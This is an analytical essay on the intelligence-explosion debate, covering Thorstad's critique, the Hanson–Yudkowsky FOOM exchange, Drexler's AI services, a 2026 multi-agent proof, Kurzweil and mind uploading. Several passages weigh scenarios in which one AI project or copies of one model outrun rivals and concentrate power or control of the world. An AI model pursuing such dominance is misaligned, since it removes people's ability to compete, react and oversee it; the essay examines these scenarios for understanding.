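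The commenter RobertM asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of the explosion itself. The paper contains part of an answer, where Thorstad invites advocates to name a plausible measure of intelligence on which AI has improved exponentially.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad, like many social scientists, thinks that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones have been made, just as fish get harder to catch once those in the shallows are gone. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

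The example closest to AI is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into them.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) had raised the same worry about AI, and added that the subject matter may get harder as well as the algorithms. It quotes Allen and Greaves, who wrote in 2011 of a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. Thorstad grants that machines would cope better than people with a growing body of knowledge. But he thinks the underlying problem is that fewer good ideas remain to be found, which would be true whoever did the research.

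The evidence that ideas get harder to find is good, but its implications are less clear. Thorstad writes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. But research effort can compound too. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort required rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If AI followed the same pattern, and each doubling of its capability also doubled the research that AI systems did in a year, then a first doubling that took 24 months would be followed by a second that took 14 and a third that took eight. Infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total. With yearly research doubling each time, progress would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

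A reader of Kruus's *Summary* made this point against a blog post in which Thorstad says that the pace must slow if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. The reader added that the paper avoids this mistake. When Sevilla pressed him, Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive, because an advocate can always strengthen the growth assumptions to offset them. The dispute is then about whether better AI would add research effort that quickly.

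### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third reason, which draws on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is that the parts of a process that are hard to improve limit the whole. If engineers eliminate nine tenths of a program's running time but cannot reduce the rest, the program runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects self-improvement to be limited in the same way. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, so there may be little left to gain. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

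RobertM objected that an intelligent search goes around obstacles, and that bottlenecks did not keep AI from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. Another commenter on Harris argued that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. Developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. These replies work well for software, because the tenfold limit assumes that the program keeps its slow step, which a programmer may be able to avoid. They work less well for hardware, because improving it can mean waiting for a new factory, a delay that chess programs did not face between games.

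Even so, a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. These bottlenecks are a strong objection to growth that keeps accelerating, but a much weaker one to a single large jump in speed. Researchers have not settled how much they limit progress. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and Halperin find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. A July 2026 Epoch AI report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

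The fourth reason is that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through it, which may overheat the circuit. A new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects interfere. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in this decade, and most of the others thought it already had.

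Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist, so the disagreement is over where they lie. They would prevent an intelligence explosion only if they took effect before superintelligence was reached. The end of Moore's law would not show that they do, because it limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developers could still buy more chips or write better algorithms. Thorstad allows that new resources or methods may get around some constraints, but he expects growth to slow in the meantime.

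### More computing power, modest gains

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power that people applied grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. (For chess, this partly depends on whether ratings are the right scale.)

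Thorstad also offers a simpler test. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what "intelligence" means in it, and why a machine with more of it would be proportionately better at designing machines. The alternative is to reject the figure and admit that exponential growth in intelligence would require faster than exponential growth in hardware, and that hyperbolic growth would require even more.

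This is the most important of the five reasons, because it challenges the assumption that made an explosion possible despite diminishing returns. It concerns how intelligent each system becomes, but extra computing power can also run more systems. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote the paper, which Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced that July.

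One reader of the announcement on an online forum objected that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not double the quality of its results. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks rather than all refine one answer. In one example, a leading laboratory can duplicate Ava, its most talented engineer. The copies would bring no new ideas or training, but they could retrain, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less able people. The reader thought that a few Avas would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "groupthink factory" because they would all share the same blind spots.

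Neither side had measurements of how much copies of an AI add to research, but the copies would not have to be perfect for progress to speed up. In the calculation based on Moore's law, each doubling took 14% more research than the last, so each doubling would only have to add more than 14% to the research effort. The true figure for AI may be much higher than the one for chips. If it is not, Thorstad's objection holds only if copies are nearly useless, and Thompson's survey of five fields does not show that they are.

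### The charges against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad calls this evidence local because it comes only from Turing's day, a favourable time when easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad grants that the thesis held then, but with gains of 10% per generation, it would have to keep holding for 49 generations.

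He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but still could not have designed a computer. Chalmers can avoid this objection by referring to design ability throughout, as his restatement with *G* allows. But then Turing's machines would need some design ability, and it is not obvious that they had any. The gap in design ability between Turing and the average person would also have to be small, but Turing's achievements suggest that it was very large. Both charges seem correct, but they remove the evidence for the proportionality thesis without showing that it is false.

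Thorstad mainly objects that Bostrom reads too much into plausible scenarios. For example, Bostrom suggests that once engineers had emulated a brain, they might quickly improve the emulation by simplifying its neurons. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason to expect such gains to be large or to last, and notes that Bostrom also expects diminishing returns soon. Thorstad makes the same argument about gains from extra hardware.

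Thorstad responds to the example of the machine that reads the Library of Congress by saying that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is weak because no single person has read the whole library. Today's language models support his conclusion better, because they have absorbed enormous amounts of text without becoming superintelligent. Thorstad also dismisses Bostrom's suggestion that a single software insight might be enough, on the grounds that it restates the hypothesis without evidence that such an insight is likely.

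Finally, Thorstad disputes the historical assumption in Bostrom's hyperbolic model that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. He argues that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

The first of these corrections is less serious than he suggests. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more *unit* of capacity. Over 21 doublings, chip capacity rose more than two-million-fold. If effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, effort per unit fell more than 100,000-fold, and growth in Bostrom's model would still be hyperbolic. The second correction can prevent an explosion in the model. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence but takes more effort than the last, recalcitrance rises and there is no explosion. The case against Bostrom's model therefore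 depends on the fifth reason and on how one measures intelligence.

### Weak and strong hypotheses

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the hypothesis in two ways. First, they use a mathematical model and data on progress in machine learning to argue that strong growth is plausible. Second, they distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from the strong one that Thorstad attacks, and argue that the weak version has better arguments for it, faces less serious objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Similarly, the abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* states that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could, within a short time, credibly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

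In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad rejected the distinction without naming anyone who draws it. He described the weak hypothesis as the claim that AI would reach human-level general intelligence, but that its growth need not accelerate or take it orders of magnitude beyond us. He called this an entirely different claim that needs a separate discussion, and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back out of what people had said. He said everybody had agreed on the definition until very recently.

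The history is more complicated than that. In 2007, Yudkowsky separated a modest core claim about the intelligence explosion from a strong one, and Chalmers's argument requires only constant percentage gains over decades. But Chalmers also argues for superintelligence, so he does not advocate the weak hypothesis as Thorstad describes it.

An intermediate outcome is also possible. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Harris, would count it as a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold within a decade, which requires growth of about 26% a year. That is far faster than most economists expect, but it doesn't require infinite growth and is compatible with people staying in control.

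The importance of the weak hypothesis depends on whether it is nearly as worrying as the stronger one, and Thorstad's paper gives three reasons to doubt that it is. If powerful AI emerges more slowly, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to react, so a single system is less likely to end up in control of the world. If it is also less powerful, those who predict a catastrophe have to explain how it could cause one. Thorstad adds that a distant threat is less urgent, because safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones. This last point has little force against Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, who expect rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, as it already does. The other two are harder to answer without estimates of how much warning people would get and how capable a system must be before it is dangerous.

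## Greater intelligence as the work of many agents

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate on a shared blog, mainly about whether rivals could keep up with a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky predicted "FOOM", by which he meant, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far more intelligent than anything else around. Hanson mainly disputed that the increase would be local. He expected the gains to spread through an economy of many competing projects.

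### Could one project outrun the world?

In the posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each one to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why a plan for self-improving AI should look any better.

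Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In his later book *The Age of Em*, he writes that the local scenario requires the opposite, with a small team with tiny resources finding one big innovation in software architecture (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

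Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". Human brains have done all the inventing in recorded history, and no invention, including the mouse, has redesigned the brain. An AI that rewrote its own design would change the inventor itself, so he saw little use in extending old growth curves past that point.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued that the economy has switched to a much faster growth rate only a few times, and that each switch took less time than the previous economy had needed to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's extrapolation implied that after the next switch the economy would double about once a month. At that rate, it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year.

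Hanson expected others to share in the gains. He argued that humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy what made human brains better, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He thought that if companies raced to emulate a human brain, the winner was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. At most, a leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

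In an economy that doubles every month, though, a one-year lead amounts to 12 doublings, or a factor of 4,096. Hanson's estimate applied to an earlier stage, when the first emulations would still cost too much to sell. But if growth speeds up and copying does not, the same delay gives the leader a larger advantage.

In the post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued from the evolution of the brain. Humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, and their brains have similar gross anatomy, which he took as weak evidence that a few final changes can make a mind far more powerful. He also argued that having more brains is a poor substitute for having a bigger one. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot replace a person. He thought a thousand scientists who talk to one another would likewise not equal a single mind that had read all their papers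 and could connect their contents directly, because words carry so little information.

Yudkowsky added that if several small brains worked better than one large one, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. A commenter granted that evolution had no smooth path to four heads, but thought two arguing hemispheres would have been more realistic. Yudkowsky also complained that admirers of groups had never compared a hundred humans with one mind whose brain was fifty times human size, though he had not made that comparison either.

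The outline of Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, in *New report*, includes the question of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from cleverer individuals and how much from the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap, the gap is weaker evidence that a mind with a somewhat better brain design would far surpass all others.

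In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from spreading by imitation, as past ones had. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, which he thought unlikely, a human could not install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs. Both could be right, because rival AI projects can run each other's software if they obtain it, so they might keep up with the leader while unaided humans fell behind them all.

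Carl Shulman raised a different problem. A project that emulated a few loyal, like-minded experts could copy them by the million and regularly restore the copies from saved versions to keep their values from diverging. Hanson replied that companies would choose people for sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman doubted that a US or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. Hanson's examples of twins and ideologues are weak evidence here, because people can't be restored to an earlier state when they start to disagree, as emulations could be.

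### Research as a set of services

In most of these scenarios, an agent with its own goals does the improving. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traced this assumption to idealised models of human decision makers and proposed an alternative called *comprehensive AI services*. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the reasoning in workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. He argued that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. The technology then improves recursively and provides a growing range of services, including the development of new services.

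A group of AI services can together produce a system for any job, even if no single service can learn every job. To make a translator for a rare language, for example, one service might collect texts, a second might train a model on them and a third might test it. The finished translator would only translate. Good's cycle of machines designing better machines could therefore run without his ultraintelligent machine, and Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes an intelligence explosion that comes before any single general agent. Developers could still build agents, but Drexler, quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, calls them products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

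OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. His prediction of separate, specialised services has proved less accurate, since one language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler's model also gives companies little reason to stop at services, because a customer who wants a business to run with almost no supervision would pay for an agent that pursues open-ended goals. Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the advice not to build such agents needs its own argument, separate from the claim that progress is possible without them.

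### Networks of people and machines

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a "global brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, he argued that a disembodied AI could not become superintelligent by working on itself, because intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed a web whose links would grow stronger with use, much as connections between neurons do. Billions of people already gather information for the global brain, so it avoids Benthall's objection that a program cannot get new data by rewriting itself. But it is hard to say when such a network would count as a mind, or what would show that it had become one.

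Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units rather than upgrading individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the group. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. On this view, the next leap will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in a society that grows "like a city".

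Their experimental evidence comes from an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning resembled a debate between distinct perspectives, with questions and corrections. After amplifying this pattern, the researchers concluded that it caused the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason more conversationally.

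These results support the idea that good reasoning works like an argument among several people, but a single model produced all the voices. If one system can debate itself, superhuman reasoning may not need a society of separate minds, and Yudkowsky could cite the same experiments for his own view.

### The Navier–Stokes team

In September 2026, a much larger group of agents, from OpenAI, proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean.

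OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Agents could send messages within their own group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and found a breakdown.

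OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Lean verification took another 17 hours.

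In their work on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At one message for every 48,000 tokens, far more of their output went to thinking than to communicating. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

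The agents communicated in text. Yudkowsky thought such a narrow channel would hold back a group of scientists, but it was sufficient for this problem. It is unclear how much using many agents helped. OpenAI did not report a comparison with one agent, or a hundred, given the same total computing power, and because the model also changed, it is harder to separate the effect of more agents from that of better ones.

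People also made many of the decisions that a self-directed team would have to make. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, and moved the agents to it. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down.

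The episode fits Hanson's expectation that knowledge leaks. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve a version of the Euler problem. Within five days of hearing them, OpenAI had a proof for Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the two mathematicians' work had influenced the company's proof, though it followed a similar method. Even if OpenAI learned only that a rival had succeeded, that was enough to start the race.

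### Are copies worth as much as researchers?

Ten thousand copies of a model may solve far fewer problems than ten thousand mathematicians. Suppose that each copy independently has one chance in a thousand of finding a crucial idea. The chance that all 10,000 miss it is then about 1 in 22,000. But suppose that for half of all problems, the crucial idea is one that no copy will ever consider. The team will then fail on at least half of the problems, even with another million copies.

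Shared errors do similar damage when copies vote or average their judgements. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, then *n* copies are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges of the same quality. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten judges, and no number of copies is worth more.

The harm from a shared bias depends on the task. In mathematics one correct copy is enough, because the proof checker Lean rejects the others' mistakes. No comparable check exists for deciding which research programme to pursue for the next ten years, so a shared bias there could go unnoticed. Different instructions can make copies less alike, which is presumably why OpenAI told its groups to diversify, but they cannot produce an idea that the model can't reach from any starting point.

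Human researchers have shared blind spots too. Most mathematicians who worked on these equations had come to rely on computer simulations, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were unusual in working without them. Their approach led to the solution. The agents could read about it, so their success doesn't show whether 10,000 copies would have tried that approach on their own.

Copies that think alike and pursue the same goal may also amount to a single agent. OpenAI could move its agents from one problem to another at will, and from the outside they acted as one project with one owner. Shulman's cartel would be similar. An intelligence made of many parts can therefore concentrate power as much as a single mind, and the debates inside a reasoning model are not evidence that power will be spread among many parties.

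Evans and colleagues want to prevent such concentration with institutions in which AI systems check one another. In one example, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for unfair effects on particular groups. They propose giving the government's systems distinct values, but if the auditor and the hiring algorithm run on the same underlying model, they may share blind spots.

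## Humans who become more than human

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence would make people more intelligent, either by improving the human brain or by linking it closely to a computer. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, prefer these routes because people would then become superintelligent instead of falling behind machines.

Chalmers reaches a similar preference by elimination. He sees four possibilities for humans once machines are far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation would mean ignoring progress elsewhere in the world, and life as inferiors could lose much of its significance. He therefore favours integration, in which people become superintelligent too.

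### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects integration to happen through ordinary technological progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001), he argues that technology develops as biological evolution does, with each stage supplying better tools for the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If that doubling time stayed constant, the twenty-first century would bring about 14,800 years of progress at the year 2000 rate. Kurzweil's figure is about 20,000 because he thinks the doubling time also gets shorter.

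Nobody can check these totals, since "progress" has no unit. Computing power per dollar does have one, and Kurzweil plotted it for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He explains the pattern with a model that comes down to two equations:

*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*

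Here *V* is the computing power a dollar buys, *W* is knowledge of how to build computers, *N* is spending on computing, and *a* and *b* are constants. Better computers help engineers learn faster, and what they learn goes into better computers. With constant spending, *V* grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the percentage by which *V* grows each year also grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The equations do imply this, although an algebra error gives him a final formula that grows more slowly. Unlike hyperbolic growth, double exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's singularity would look like a break in history only from our present, limited perspective.

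The usual objection is that no technology improves exponentially for long. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Kurzweil agrees, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

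This reply extrapolates from four transitions between technologies. A series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if each new technology arrives in time and improves enough, which the model doesn't guarantee. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, which Thorstad would deny because he thinks good ideas get harder to find. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, and spending stayed constant, computing power would increase only with the square of time.

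Kurzweil's forecasts about computers have been more accurate than his forecasts about brain scanning. He put the brain's processing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010, which they did about two years late. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and language models began to do so near the end of that decade. He also expected that by 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan the brain from inside by traveling through its capillaries, but nothing close to this exists.

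That failure matters because the merger of people and machines depends on technology of this kind. Kurzweil says each connection in the brain performs only about 200 calculations a second, roughly ten million times slower than an electronic circuit. People also cannot copy skills to one another the way computers can, so he expects people to move more and more of their thinking onto machines. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, both put the singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that AI will do "everything that any human being can do" by 2029 and that merging with it will multiply our intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

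Kurzweil adds that civilisation will remain human, because the new intelligence will come from human designs. But a civilisation could remain human in this sense even if no living person survived the change.

### Improving the living brain

People might improve their brains with genetic engineering, drugs, surgery, education or implants. Chalmers thinks this could start an intelligence explosion, since enhanced people might find further enhancements that we would miss. But he expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage". Biological processing is slow, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think. Past some point, nonbiological systems would be faster and more intelligent, and anyone who wanted to keep up would have to give up their biological core.

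*Biointelligence Explosion* takes the opposite view, that people who can edit their own genes will redesign human nature at an exponentially growing pace. Generation time is a serious difficulty for this idea. If each generation of edited children were 10% more intelligent than its parents and took 25 years to grow up and edit the next, a hundredfold rise in intelligence would take 49 generations, or more than 1,200 years. Editing adults might be quicker, but genes have much of their effect on the brain while it is growing.

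Hanson argued in 2012 that human intelligence is already rising without enhancement. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but not to superintelligence.

Brain implants are still medical devices that restore lost abilities, and as of 2026 none has made a healthy person more intelligent. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) mentions an artificial hippocampus under development for people who have trouble forming memories. Elon Musk's company Neuralink first put an implant in a person in January 2024, and the paralysed recipient could move a computer cursor by thinking. Other experimental implants turn attempted speech into text.

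Emulating a human brain is further off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and their connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. In 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

A map also does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change with learning, so it is not an emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still have no simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. This pace fits Chalmers's timeline of up to three centuries better than Kurzweil's, unless AI speeds up neuroscience as much as it has sped up mathematics.

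### Would an upload be conscious?

*Uploading* means moving a mind from a brain to a computer. In the destructive form, technicians might freeze a brain, record it slice by slice and load the result into a simulation. In the nondestructive form, the original brain survives the scan. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate a neuron and then replace it, one neuron at a time.

Philosophers disagree about whether the result would have experiences. Searle and Block are sympathetic to the view that consciousness requires biology. Functionalists, including Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, think the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how neurons could be either.

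Chalmers's main argument uses gradual uploading, in which artificial parts replace the brain's parts one at a time. If each artificial part has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the part it replaces, the person behaves just as before and insists that nothing has changed. If consciousness vanished suddenly along the way, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to turn a fully conscious person into one with no experience at all. If it faded gradually, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would stay throughout and that a complete upload would be conscious.

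The weaker step in Chalmers's argument is the one ruling out a gradual fading of consciousness. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, so a person can be badly wrong about their own experience. But their brains are damaged and they walk into furniture, whereas the partial upload does everything correctly. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology can answer that this perfect performance would hide the loss. Chalmers's argument makes that view harder to hold but doesn't refute it.

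Chalmers's reasoning also applies only to exact copies. An implant that makes someone more intelligent has to change how the brain works, so the person would not behave as before. In a *Nautilus* excerpt from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that if AI cannot be conscious, replacing the brain areas responsible for consciousness with a chip would end a person's conscious life. Chalmers's reasoning bears on this risk most directly for people who upload first and enhance themselves afterwards.

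### Would it be the same person?

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without destroying his brain. BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer, both remember being Dave. It seems natural that BioDave is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain would turn him into Dave, so on this pessimistic argument destructive uploading is death.

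The optimistic argument starts with gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If he survives every step, he survives the whole process. Anyone who denies that he survives has to accept that replacing a very small part of a brain, perhaps a single neuron, can kill a person. In that case, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us too. The surgeons could also do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, it is hard to see why an instant one would kill him.

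The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks the optimist should say that nondestructive uploading splits Dave in two. Derek Parfit argued that when a person divides, neither resulting person is identical to the original, but both continue the original in the way that matters. The pessimist should say that the intermediate stages are essential, just as a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a different ship. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a version of the pessimist's reply. It accepts only gradual uploading, on the basis of a difference in how a thing's earlier states cause its later ones.

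Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving uploading but would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and would choose it himself over life in an increasingly slow body. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation, which rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31% towards the view that it would kill them. The 2020 edition included a question about uploading, and just over half of respondents favoured the view that it would kill the person.

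Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists even though the molecules change. Schneider calls this view *patternism* and tests it on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still in the scanner and still dying. He and the android share a pattern but cannot both be Jake, so having the right pattern is not enough. Schneider considers adding that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. That would make the man in the scanner the real Jake, but Schneider thinks it would also rule out survival by any kind of uploading. This inference seems hasty, because devices that replaced neurons inside Jake's skull would not make him jump from one place to another.

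Turner and Schneider also reject the comparison between minds and software. A program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location or effects, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. A patternist could reply that a person is a running program, which has both a location and effects. But two computers can run the same program at once, so the problem of Jake and the android returns. Turner and Schneider provisionally advise people to avoid implants that replace brain tissue and prefer biological enhancements. If Chalmers is right about the limits of biology, people who take this advice will eventually fall behind.

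Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, thinks people can decide against uploading without settling any of this. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he argues that uploading is irrational because the risk of failure can never be eliminated. Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might cause death covers far too many actions to guide anyone.

If continued biological life is worth *B* to someone, a successful upload is worth *U*, and the chance that uploading kills is *p*, then uploading has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*U* > *B*. At a 10% risk, uploaded life has to be about 11% better than biological life. For Jake, who will soon die anyway, *B* is so small that even a large risk might be worth taking. For healthy people, Agar's conclusion holds only if uploaded life would be little better than biological life, or worse.

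### Would it be good to be posthuman?

Transhumanists think life as more than a human could be much better. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom 2008) defines a *posthuman* as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three general capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition, and emotion, which includes the capacity to enjoy life. A person of ordinary intelligence who could stay healthy for 300 years would qualify. The philosopher David Roden instead uses the word for descendants of humans that have become independent of human society.

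Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether enhancement is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society. As part of his case, he says people already value the capacities posthumans would have. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64% thought reaching that age would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. This suggests that people want long lives more than they admit, though it doesn't show that they want to live to 500.

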